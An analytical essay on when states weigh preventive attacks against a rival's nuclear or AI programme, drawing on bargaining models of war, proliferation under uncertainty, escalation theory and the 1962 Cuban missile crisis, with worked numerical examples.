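# Attack or Accept: How Great Powers Weigh Force Against a Rival's Nuclear or AI Programme

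## The choice between attacking a programme and living with it

A state that finds a rival building a powerful new technology can attack the programme, accept it, or try something in between. Since 1945 governments have faced this choice mainly over nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking the Soviet programme and later the Chinese one, but ordered neither attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Iran's programme came under attack in 2025 and again in 2026. In the past few years security writers have begun to ask the same question about artificial intelligence (AI), mainly about the United States and China. Some propose that states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

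Whether the nuclear record is any guide to AI depends on how alike the two choices are, and comparing them takes a common vocabulary.

### Two years' warning

Suppose state A's intelligence service reports that state B, a long-standing rival, will have a powerful new capability in about two years. The two are now roughly equal in strength, and B shows no sign of preparing to attack, but A expects to lose ground in every dispute between them once B has the capability. This expected change in relative strength is a *power shift*. B may promise not to exploit the shift, but it cannot bind itself today to keep that promise in three years. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

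If A attacked now, its attack would be *preventive*, meaning that it was meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even though the rival was not about to attack. The political scientist Jack Levy's *Preventive War* defines the term in much the same way, as the use of force to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between two states. If instead A's satellites showed crews loading B's bombers, and A struck because it believed B was about to, the attack would be *pre-emptive*. A state that pre-empts thinks war is coming within days whatever it does, and hopes to gain an advantage by striking first. A preventive attack starts a war that might never have happened, because the attacker would rather fight now than from a weaker position later.

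American officials confused pre-emption with prevention so often in the 2000s that the strategist Colin Gray wrote a monograph to separate the two. According to its foreword, pre-emption is not controversial; Gray's point was that the political, military, moral and strategic arguments of the time had all been about prevention. Attacks meant to keep a rival from getting its first nuclear weapon are preventive, whatever governments call them, because a state without a bomb cannot be about to use one.

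### From acceptance to full war

A has six options, which in rising order of force are acceptance, diplomacy, economic denial, covert sabotage, a limited strike and full war.

Acceptance, or *toleration*, means letting B acquire the capability and relying on deterrence, defence or diplomacy afterwards. This usually requires more of A, which may have to match the capability, protect its own forces better, or make new promises to frightened allies. Diplomacy before that point aims to stop or cap the programme by offering B something it wants more, usually with inspectors to check that B complies.

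Economic denial means withholding what a programme needs, and American controls on AI chips are a current example. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from a careers charity, describes how the American and Dutch governments have since 2019 blocked sales to China of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Since December 2024 American rules have also barred sales to China of the very fast memory that AI chips require. Denial can lead to war even though it is milder than bombing, because a state that expects to run short of something vital may decide to fight sooner. In the collection that contains Levy's essay, Dale Copeland argues that Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 because restrictive trade policies threatened to cut it off from resources it badly needed, and that its leaders chose a desperate war over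 decline.

A state can covertly sabotage a rival's programme, for example by planting a computer worm in a control system or faulty parts in a shipment. This is attractive because the victim may not know whom to punish. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, points out that a large strike with bombs or missiles would be obvious, while a cyberattack, sabotage or assassination might stay hidden, which weakens any threat to retaliate.

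A limited strike is *kinetic action* (physical destruction by bombs, missiles or drones) against the programme alone. In a full war, A targets B's armed forces or government. *Preemptive and Preventive War*, a taxonomy of such uses of force, draws a similar distinction between a strike and a campaign. The distinction is harder to maintain in a crisis, because A controls only the size of its first attack and B decides how to respond. The *escalation risk* is the probability that a limited attack leads to a larger war.

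Governments can skip rungs on this ladder, and they often combine them, for instance by negotiating while sanctions are in force. But the slower options use up warning time. If A has two years' warning and spends eighteen months on talks and export controls, it has six months left in which to strike, and by then the programme is larger and perhaps underground.

### What there is to attack

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. For most new programmes, producing it is the hardest part. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Engineers raise this share in stages, usually by passing uranium gas through chains of centrifuges. Ordinary power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons designers want about 90 per cent.

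The early stages of enrichment take most of the work. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Removing 825 of the other atoms raises that share to 4 per cent, removing another 140 raises it to 20 per cent, and removing about 27 more raises it to roughly 90 per cent. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but the pattern is the same. A state with a stock of partly enriched uranium has already done most of the work, so an attack that wrecks its centrifuges but misses the stock may not delay it for long.

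The plutonium route needs a reactor and a plant for separating the plutonium from spent fuel. On either route, the programme depends on a few large, specialised sites and on a material that governments cannot buy on the open market. An attacker that destroys the right buildings can halt production for as long as the rival takes to replace them. The rival can make this harder by burying the plants or dividing the work among small hidden sites, and scientists who survive an attack will still have their knowledge.

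An AI programme consists of chips, the data centres that house them, electricity, researchers, data, and trained models. Developers train a model by running vast amounts of data through many thousands of specialised chips. This produces a file of numbers called the model's *weights*. Anyone who has the file can copy it and run the model elsewhere with enough hardware.

China's scarce inputs are chips and memory. Zilan Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but cannot turn the surplus into computing power without advanced chips. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage in AI computing power at roughly 16 to 1. This scarcity makes economic denial better suited to hindering an AI programme than it might first appear. It also makes a data centre look like the counterpart of an enrichment plant, because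 both are big buildings full of equipment that is hard to replace.

A data centre, however, need not be in the country that uses it. Chinese firms rent a lot of computing power abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle. In 2025, by the same account, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented about 300 servers there, and planned to train their model and fly home with it. Attacking those servers would have meant bombing Malaysia, and would not have destroyed the model once the engineers had taken it home.

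Copying further limits what an attack can achieve. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, downloaded the Chinese firm Z.ai's model from a public website and ran it on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A strike on Z.ai could not delete that copy. Developers can also imitate a rival's model without its weights by training their own model on its answers to millions of questions, a method called distillation. An attack on data centres would mostly reduce a rival's capacity to train its next model and to run existing ones at scale.

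Choosing targets is also harder with AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and infrastructure that outsiders can observe, while AI's military and civilian uses are deeply entangled and often functionally identical. A state trying to destroy a rival's military AI might therefore have to destroy part of the rival's civilian economy.

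Most of this debate concerns a capability that does not exist yet, or at least there is no agreement that it does. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. AGI's arrival may not be marked by a clear event like a first nuclear test, which seismographs can record. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides the rivalry into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. But these phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually and without an observable sign, which would leave State A's two-year deadline with no clear end.

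American models are ahead of Chinese ones, by a margin that depends on the measure. CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. CAISI (2026) had earlier put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate of up to nine months after new American limits on rented chips and on distillation. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models trailed by only 3 per cent on benchmark scores, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

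### Five questions

Whatever the technology, A's leaders need answers to the same five questions.

1. **What would toleration cost?** This is the loss they expect if B succeeds, which might be anything from a weaker hand in negotiations to the destruction of their state.
2. **What would the attack itself cost?** The bill includes lives and aircraft, B's reprisals, lost trade and the anger of allies.
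3. **How much delay would it buy?** *Delay bought* is the time by which an attack sets the programme back, compared with what would have happened without it. If B needed two years before the attack and needs five after it, A has bought three.
4. **How likely is escalation?** A cheap strike can still be a bad bet if it carries a small chance of a very large war.
5. **How good is the intelligence?** A must know where the important sites are, how close B is to success, and whether there are other sites it has not found.

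A rough sum, with invented numbers, shows how the answers fit together. Say that living with B's capability would cost A 10 units a year, that an attack would cost 5 units and buy three years, and that the larger war it might set off would cost 400. The attack spares A 30 units of loss for an outlay of 5, a gain of 25. It is worth making only if the chance of the larger war is below 25 in 400, or about 6 per cent. If the attack buys one year instead of three, the limit falls to little more than 1 per cent. In symbols, attack is cheaper than toleration when

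*T × d > C + p × W*

where *T* is the yearly cost of toleration, *d* the delay in years, *C* the cost of the attack, *p* the escalation risk and *W* the cost of the larger war.

The sum leaves out several possibilities. The attack would be worth more if B's government fell or changed its mind during the delay, and less if B rebuilt faster and in secret. Diplomacy or denial might achieve the same three-year delay with less harm. Intelligence has no symbol of its own because it determines how far A can trust the values of all the others.

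### Estimates and hindsight

Historians may later be able to answer each of the five questions differently from the leaders who faced it. Suppose A's leaders attack because of a report of two years, and B's archives show decades later that the true figure was six, or that B had a second site A never found. This evidence helps historians judge whether the attack worked, but it cannot explain why A attacked. A historian who assumes the leaders knew it will mistake misinformed leaders for foolish ones. A good outcome can also mislead, because a one-in-ten risk of a great war was still one in ten even if no war came.

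The delay an attack caused is especially hard to establish, even with the archives open, because it depends on how the programme would have progressed without the attack. Those who ordered the attack also have reasons to overstate the delay, and those who suffered it have reasons to understate it.

The evidence on AI consists of estimates, with almost no outcomes to check them against. No state has openly attacked a rival's AI programme to keep it from reaching AGI, and nobody has seen what AGI would do for the state that had it. Leaders may therefore act on bad estimates. Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, so the fear that a rival will soon be able to disarm them could prompt a preventive attack even if no AI could ever deliver such a strike.

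A milder version of the problem is already visible in Washington. The research group Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average and never by less than four. Yet Qian found a persistent belief there that China was catching up or about to win, and nobody she asked had a clear answer to how large an American lead would be enough. The published numbers do not settle the matter. On LiveBench, the test behind one part of the Bloomberg comparison, the leading Chinese model scored 81.1 and the best model from the American company Anthropic scored 83.4. When the top models score this close together, a two-point gap may represent several months of development or very little.

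## Why a coming shift in power can lead to war

To avoid an attack, State B could offer State A concessions that would make toleration less harmful to A. A's comparison of attack with toleration leaves this out because it treats the harm from toleration as fixed. Since a war would hurt both states, some offer should leave both better off than fighting. A theory of preventive war has to explain why B cannot make that offer, or why A would not believe it.

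### The bargain that should exist

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the puzzle with a sum of money. Two players can split $100 in any way they agree on. If they cannot agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth an average of $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), and neither should accept less. But any split that gives each player between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting.

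The same is true when one side is stronger. If A would win a war with probability *p*, both states prefer peace under any division that gives A a share of the stakes close to *p*. The range of such shares is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. This requires only fairly mild assumptions, mainly that leaders do not enjoy taking risks with their countries and that the states can divide what they are disputing, or compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues.

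Fearon finds that most of the usual explanations for war do not address this point. The lack of a world government to stop states from fighting does not explain why they would choose war over a less destructive deal. A's expectation of gaining from a war does not explain it either, because A would gain more from the right bargain.

One remaining explanation for war is that states have secrets and reasons to lie about them. If both players in the money game were certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. States cannot easily solve this problem by talking. If Japan had told Russia before the war of 1904 that its army was better than the Russians thought, Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have made winning harder.

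The other explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause war even between states that know everything about each other.

### A two-period example

Suppose A and B have something worth 1 to divide today and will have more to divide later, worth *V* in total. A would win a war today with probability *p1*, but once B has its new capability, that probability falls to *p2*. A war reduces A's payoff by *c*. Assume that a war today settles both divisions for good, and that without a war the later division follows relative power, so A gets a share *p2* of the later stakes.

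If A fights now, it can expect *p1*(1 + *V*) − *c*. If it does not fight, the most B can do for it today is hand over the whole of today's stake, and A will get *p2V* later. A therefore prefers war when

*p1*(1 + *V*) − *c* > 1 + *p2V*

which rearranges to

(*p1* − *p2*)*V* > (1 − *p1*) + *c*

The left side is what A will lose later because of its decline. The right side is the losses from fighting, plus the part of today's stake that A gives up by gambling on a war instead of accepting the whole stake without a fight.

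Suppose, for illustration, that *p1* is 0.8, *p2* is 0.5 and *V* is 9. The left side is then 2.7. If a war would cost A 1.5, the right side is 1.7 and A attacks. If it would cost 3, the right side is 3.2 and A tolerates B's programme.

In this example, A attacks even though a peaceful deal could leave both sides better off. The two periods are worth 10 in total. A expects 6.5 from war and B expects 2 minus its losses from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split of 7 for A and 3 for B. To give A its 7, B would have to hand over today's entire stake of 1 and then 6 of the 9 units that come later. But by then A will be able to hold out for only 4.5, and B will have no reason to give it the other 1.5. A can foresee this, so the best offer it can believe today is worth 5.5 in total, which is 1 less than it expects from fighting.

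Fearon's own model runs over an unlimited number of periods and is slightly less favourable to A, because a strengthened B offers A only just enough to make a later war not worth fighting. Fearon concludes that A may go to war simply because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept from a stronger B, even if it does not fear an attack by B.

Fearon applies this to Germany in 1914, where leaders were alarmed by the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without attacking anyone, and German and Austrian leaders feared that this would destabilise Austria-Hungary. Even if Russia had wanted to promise restraint, nobody could have enforced the promise. But German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so Fearon concludes that fear of decline made them more willing to risk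 a war but probably did not cause the war by itself.

### How large a shift, and how fast

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalised the argument. Each state can secure some minimum by fighting, and the surplus from peace is what remains of the total after subtracting both minimums. Bargaining fails when the rising state's minimum grows by more than this surplus from one period to the next.

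In the example with lower war costs, A's minimum is 6.5 and B's is 2, which leaves a surplus of 1.5. B's own war costs would add the same amount to both sides of the comparison, so they do not affect the result. If A waits, B's minimum rises from 2 to 4.5. This increase of 2.5 exceeds the surplus, so B cannot offer A enough to prevent an attack. With higher war costs, the surplus is 3, which is enough for B to make such an offer.

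For states that care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition for war simplifies to *Δ*(1 − *D*) > *D*, where *Δ* is the change in the probability of victory and *D* is the share of the disputed stakes that a war would destroy. A shift of 30 percentage points would lead to war if fighting destroyed less than about 23 per cent of the stakes. Even a shift from certain victory to certain defeat could not justify a war that destroyed more than half of them. By this reckoning, attacking makes sense for A only before B can retaliate with a large nuclear force.

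Powell shows that the same condition explains pre-emptive war. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden loss of power.

States also bargain over things that are themselves sources of strength. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad. Fearon says one of the main reasons was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. Such concessions do not always lead to war, because the weaker state may prefer to keep yielding if each one changes the balance only slightly. The risk of war is greater when the next concession, such as a mountain pass, would greatly improve the other side's chances of winning. A first nuclear weapon would probably also shift the balance greatly.

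Powell describes another cause of war, the cost of deterrence. Most models include the cost of fighting but leave out the cost of staying armed. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower wrote that he feared the second cost. If the United States had to remain ready indefinitely to inflict greater losses on the Soviet Union than it would suffer, he thought the expense would lead either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In the two-period example, when a war would cost 3, tolerating B leaves A only 0.5 better off than attacking. If deterring B would cost A more than 0.5, attacking becomes the better choice.

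These arguments show how sensible governments could end up at war, but it is less clear how well they explain the wars that have happened. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Powell himself relaxes the assumption that a state acts as one person. A faction in power may choose a war that is bad for the country if fighting and winning would improve its chances of staying in office.

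Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out that the theory explains why A starts a war, but not how fighting solves A's problem unless it destroys B altogether. If B survives, it can start rising again. The two-period example avoids this problem by assuming that a war settles everything. The problem matters more for attacks on weapons programmes, because an attack may only delay a programme.

Suppose instead that the attack preserves A's advantage over only half of the later stakes. Its benefit falls from 2.7 to 1.35, so A should tolerate the programme even if an attack costs only 1.5. At that cost, an attack is worth making only if it protects A's position over at least about 63 per cent of the later stakes. A limited strike should cost less than a full war, so it could be worth making while protecting a smaller share, provided that it stays limited.

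### When A cannot see what B is doing

In the example, A knows the shift is coming and how large it will be. Real governments have to rely on intelligence, and two pairs of political scientists have studied what happens when that intelligence is poor.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's 2014 model deals with power shifts that are large and rapid enough to create a serious danger of war, as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains. In the model, B chooses whether to cause such a shift by arming, and A sees only an imperfect signal of that choice before deciding whether to attack.

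If A could always tell whether B was arming, B would know that arming would bring an attack, so it would not arm and there would be no war. But if B has some chance of arming unnoticed, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before A finds out. A knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence. Some states attacked this way will not have been arming. Debs and Monteiro find that such mistakes become more likely as preventive war becomes more effective, and use the 2003 American invasion of Iraq as an illustration.

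In the two-period example, suppose B denies that it is arming and offers no special concession, so that A expects 0.8 of today's stake whether or not it fights. An attack saves A 2.7 units of later losses if B is arming and nothing if it is not. A should attack when the probability that B is arming, multiplied by 2.7, exceeds A's losses from the war itself. If those losses are 1.5 units, A has to be about 56 per cent sure that B is arming. If they are 0.5 units, A needs to be only 19 per cent sure, and if it acts on suspicions that weak it will be wrong about four times in five.

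Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models a different uncertainty. A correctly believes that B wants the bomb but does not know how close B is to getting it. B's programme has an early stage and an advanced stage, and in each period it may move forward. A's intelligence service sometimes learns which stage B has reached and otherwise learns nothing. If B gets a weapon, everyone finds out immediately.

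As long as the two states have no deal, B invests whenever it can. Bas and Coe focus on the case where A would attack at once if it learned that B had reached the advanced stage. If A learns that B is still at the early stage, it is completely reassured, but only for the moment. A's estimate of B's progress rises with each period without news, and may eventually be high enough for A to attack without confirmation.

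How fast A's estimate rises depends on which stage is harder to complete. Suppose that in each period B has a 20 per cent chance of completing the early stage and a 30 per cent chance of getting from the advanced stage to a bomb. Bas and Coe's formula then gives a probability that B is at the advanced stage of 15 per cent after one period without news, 41 per cent after five and 51 per cent after ten. The estimate never exceeds 58 per cent, because if B had reached the advanced stage long ago, it would probably have a bomb by now and A would know. If the chances are swapped, making the advanced stage harder to complete, the estimate reaches 70 per cent after five periods and 87 per cent after ten, and keeps rising towards certainty.

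If A's threshold for attacking were 50 per cent, it would attack after ten silent periods in the first case, and there would be a 49 per cent chance that B was still at the early stage. Bas and Coe call a war at that stage "mistaken", though A's mistake is about timing, since B does have a programme. A can also wait too long, if B has a run of luck and finishes before A's estimate reaches the threshold.

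The levelling-off depends on the assumption that nobody could miss a finished bomb. Success might go unnoticed in the race for superintelligence, to which *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory. In that case, seeing no sign of a rival's success would not reassure A.

Better intelligence would prevent some mistaken wars, but it can also reveal that a state has good reason to fight. Powell points out that Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and became more willing to fight as it grew surer that he wanted more than it would give. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* similarly warns, based on Bas and Coe's model, that better intelligence, sabotage and stronger means of attack may discourage one state from seeking nuclear weapons while encouraging another.

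### Slowing down, sharing control and accepting inspectors

B has a strong interest in avoiding an attack while it is still weak. It could slow its programme, share its new strength with A, or let inspectors in. Any of these might prevent a war, but each depends on conditions that may be hard to meet.

Slowing down helps because B can concede more while A is still strong enough to insist on it. Suppose B delays its programme so that 3 of the 9 later units are divided before the balance shifts. B can then concede up to 4 units in advance (today's 1 and these 3), and A can expect half of the remaining 6 afterwards. A would get up to 7 in total, compared with the 6.5 it expects from war after subtracting 1.5 for its losses, so B can now make a credible offer that A prefers to war. To hold B to the slower timetable, A can threaten to attack if B speeds up again, but the threat works only if A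 would notice in time.

Sharing control would make the shift smaller without requiring B to give up all of its expected gain. With the same numbers, A prefers peace as long as its later chance of winning a war stays above about 61 per cent, instead of falling to 50. European states that gained territory were once expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did. Fearon interprets this practice as a way of limiting shifts in power, which reduced the incentive to attack the states that had gained. Joint control of a weapons plant is easier to undo than a transfer of territory, because the plant has to be in somebody's country, and that country's government can expel its partners.

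Inspections can reduce A's uncertainty. If inspectors would catch B arming early enough for A to respond, the threat of attack should deter B from trying, as it does in Debs and Monteiro's model when A can see what B is doing. Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, compare what happens when governments can arm secretly with what happens when outsiders can verify their actions. They find that deterrence by doubt, in which a state keeps its rivals unsure whether it has the bomb, can be efficient, but only under limited conditions. Otherwise, the ambiguity leads to arming and conflict.

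B may have reason to refuse inspectors even if it is not cheating. Like Japan in 1904, it may be unable to prove what it has without weakening its position, because a list of sites that reassures A would also give A's air force targets. Inspectors also cannot bind B's future governments. They can report that B has not built a weapon yet and give warning if B expels them, but A must still be able and willing to act on the warning.

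In separate work on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that the two states can reach a deal only if costly conflict would follow without one. Deals are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or when A believes the programme is close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal is more strongly enforced, because cheating leads to immediate conflict instead of sanctions, but it also has to be more generous to B. If B expects a generous late offer, it will turn down the early one and continue its programme.

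Fearon notes that if A could commit itself to fight later instead of giving in to a stronger B's demands, B's bargaining power would not grow and A would have no need to attack now. But A has trouble making this promise for much the same reason that B has trouble making its own. B would know that, when the time came, A would lose less by giving in than by fighting.

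## How a limited attack can grow into a larger war: Cuba, 1962

The bargaining models treat an attack as one decision with known losses. But a country that strikes a weapons programme learns its full losses only after the other side has responded. Cold War strategists developed several accounts of how the fighting might then grow. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a good case for testing them because President John F. Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings and historians have since obtained many of the Soviet documents.

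### Climbing the ladder

The American strategist Herman Kahn pictured escalation as a ladder running from a disagreement between states to all-out nuclear war. It had 44 rungs in seven groups, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022). Kahn meant it as an aid to thinking, since real crises need not follow it rung by rung. According to the same article, a state is especially likely to keep climbing when its existence is at stake, because backing down then looks more dangerous than going on, or when it is losing at the current level of fighting. Some writers have since proposed similar ladders for attacks on AI programmes.

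Kahn became more hopeful about controlling escalation after Cuba. Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon* notes that in 1960 he wrote as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable. By 1965, when he published his escalation ladder, the world had survived the missile crisis, which suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least in its early stages. But Kahn wrote decades before American officials learned how many nuclear weapons had been in Cuba.

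A conflict can also spread to another place or another kind of warfare instead of becoming more intense where it began. *Back to the Brink*, a paper from the Dutch security institute HCSS, calls this horizontal escalation. In 1962, Kennedy's advisers worried constantly that the Soviet Union would answer an attack on Cuba by moving against West Berlin. The paper adds that escalation leads to more escalation, because once a crisis has begun, not losing becomes a goal in its own right.

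RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), which Small Wars Journal summarises, distinguishes deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a line, for example to avoid defeat. It is inadvertent when a government acts on purpose without realising that its rival will see the act as crossing a line. For example, if American planes had bombed Cuban airfields only to protect a raid on the missiles, Soviet officers might have mistaken this for the start of an invasion. Escalation is accidental when something happens that no leader ordered, such as an officer firing without permission.

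*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, objects that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation. This is reassuring about stray pilots and disobedient officers, but less so about misunderstandings, because a leader who misreads an attack and orders retaliation has still authorised the war.

### Competing in risk

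A government cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war that would destroy its own country. The economist Thomas Schelling looked for a threat that it could credibly make, which he called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his later example of two roped climbers quarrelling at the edge of a crevasse. Nobody would believe either climber who threatened to jump, but one of them can move closer to the edge, where both might slip, and hope that the other gives in first. Another History News Network article explains that this allows a threat that seemed all-or-nothing to be made in degrees. A climber's threat to take a 60 per cent chance of falling might be believed even when a threat to fall would not be.

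This is *brinkmanship*, pressing a rival by deliberately raising a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls. Each side must decide how much risk to accept. Suppose state A would lose 20 units by giving way and 400 in a nuclear war. If A were sure that B would back down after one more dangerous step, A should take the step as long as the risk of war was below 20 in 400, or 5 per cent. If B would lose 60 units by giving way and also 400 in a war, it should accept a risk of up to 15 per cent. B has more *resolve*, meaning that it will run a greater risk before conceding.

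In practice, neither side knows the other's limit. Powell (1988) modelled such a crisis as a series of bargaining moves between two states, each uncertain of the other's resolve. This uncertainty makes a state more cautious on any one step, because the other side may not back down. If A thinks there is only an even chance that B will back down, and plans to give way itself if B does not, the most risk it should accept falls from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. But uncertainty also gives each side a reason to take the step, since the other might be about to concede.

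Military strength plays almost no part in this contest, which seems odd, since governments in a crisis argue about how many aircraft to send. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added it to the model by letting the challenger choose how much force to use. More force improves the challenger's position in the fighting but raises the risk that the fighting gets out of control. Powell's main result is that the more likely the defender is to have greater resolve, the less force the challenger uses.

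These models assume that leaders can weigh such risks calmly. Arms Control Wonk (2009) criticises the Cold War literature for relying so heavily on rational choice, because leaders might not think rationally once somebody had used a nuclear weapon. McDermott offers a psychological account in which leaders differ in risk tolerance, emotional self-control and resilience. If that is right, A's estimate of B's limit is partly a judgement of the temperament of B's leader.

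### A test for a limited strike

The earlier comparison of attack with toleration took for granted that the threat was real. A fuller version allows for doubt. A should attack if

*q × L × D > C + r × E*

where *q* is A's confidence that the threat is real. The other terms are as before, with *L* now standing for the yearly cost of toleration, *D* for the delay, *r* for the escalation risk and *E* for the cost of the larger war.

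Suppose A is 70 per cent confident, toleration would do it 10 units of harm a year, and a strike would delay the programme by two years. The left side, the harm A expects a strike to avert, is 0.7 × 10 × 2 = 14. Suppose also that the strike would do A 3 units of harm and a larger war 100. The right side, the harm A expects from striking, is then 3 + 0.05 × 100 = 8 if the escalation risk is 5 per cent, so A should attack. At 15 per cent it is 18, so A should hold back. The two sides are equal at a risk of 11 per cent. If the larger war would be nuclear and do 1,000 units of harm, they are equal at 1.1 per cent, and no intelligence service can estimate the risk of war that precisely.

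The test treats *r* as a fixed property of the attack, but *r* depends on how B replies and what A does next. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that B retaliates, a 50 per cent chance that A then strikes again, and a 20 per cent chance that the exchange escalates out of control after that. The escalation risk is the product of the three, or 5 per cent. If B is angrier than A thought, so that the chance of retaliation is 75 per cent, and public opinion would force A to strike again, the same attack carries a 15 per cent risk.

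An attack may also convince B's leaders that they need the weapon more than ever, and they may then rebuild faster. If the delay is one year instead of two, the left side falls to 7 and the attack fails the test even at the lower risk. Leaving B alone might also end in war, so *r* should include only the risk that the attack adds.

### Did the missiles matter?

On 16 October 1962, Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. He had publicly warned the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, against such a deployment the month before. An American attack would have been preventive, because nobody thought a Soviet strike was imminent. But it could not have kept the Soviet Union from getting nuclear weapons, which it already had.

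That evening, the CIA's deputy director, Marshall Carter, told Kennedy that the sites could eventually have 16 to 24 missiles with a range of about 1,100 miles, and could be fully operational within two weeks. The meeting was recorded, and JFK Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba* is a transcript. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked how much the missiles would change the strategic balance. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, replied that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought they would change it "substantially", but that his own view was "not at all".

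There was some evidence for both positions. The Soviet Union could already hit American cities with missiles fired from its own territory. But it was short of these long-range missiles and had plenty of medium-range ones, and one speaker, probably the diplomat U. Alexis Johnson, suggested that Khrushchev was using Cuba to make up for the shortage. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, granted that the missiles in Cuba were just a few more aimed at the United States, but said they could become an important reinforcement and that nobody knew how far the Soviets would go. Four days later, intelligence officers predicted that about fifty missiles would be operational by mid-December.

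Kennedy doubted the military importance of the missiles. "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway," he said. He wanted to act because he had said he would not accept them, and he thought that doing nothing now would increase the risks. He expected the Soviets to use the missiles to "squeeze us in Berlin". He remarked that he should have said the previous month that "we don't care". McNamara concluded later that evening that the problem was political, not military, because the government had promised to act and now had to find a way to do so.

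A large part of *L*, the loss from toleration, came from Kennedy's own warning. The loss was still real, because Khrushchev might well have tested a president who had backed down. But leaders can increase *L* before a crisis by promising never to accept something. The warning may also have come too late to deter the Soviets. Bundy pointed out that they had probably decided to send the missiles before Kennedy spoke.

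The advisers disagreed about how quickly to act. Taylor saw no hurry on the first evening and wanted all the photographs he could get before any strike. But McNamara thought that if the United States began with diplomacy and the missiles became operational, it would decide not to attack because the danger would be too great. Bundy thought that an attack on Cuba would by then mean general war. In the test's terms, both *r* and *E* were rising while the advisers talked. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, wondered whether, if war was coming within a year anyway, they should "get it over with". This is the reasoning behind preventive war, but five days later he argued against a surprise attack.

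On 22 October, President Kennedy received a message from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Kennedy said it contained the best argument for taking no action. He had already chosen a blockade by then.

### Ninety per cent of the known missiles

On 16 October, Kennedy sorted the possible attacks into three kinds. The smallest would destroy only the missiles, a larger one would also hit aircraft and air defences, and the largest would be an invasion. McNamara thought the smallest would take at least 50 to 100 sorties (flights by a single aircraft). The second might take 700 to 1,000 sorties a day for five days, and an invasion would need from 90,000 to more than 150,000 troops.

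The Chiefs wanted a more powerful attack and would have preferred no military action to a small one. They argued that a small attack would use up the advantage of surprise while leaving Soviet bombers and fighters free to hit back, especially at Florida, which had almost no defence against low-flying planes. Kennedy replied that the larger the attack, the greater the chance of a much broader struggle. Powell later modelled this trade-off between power and risk.

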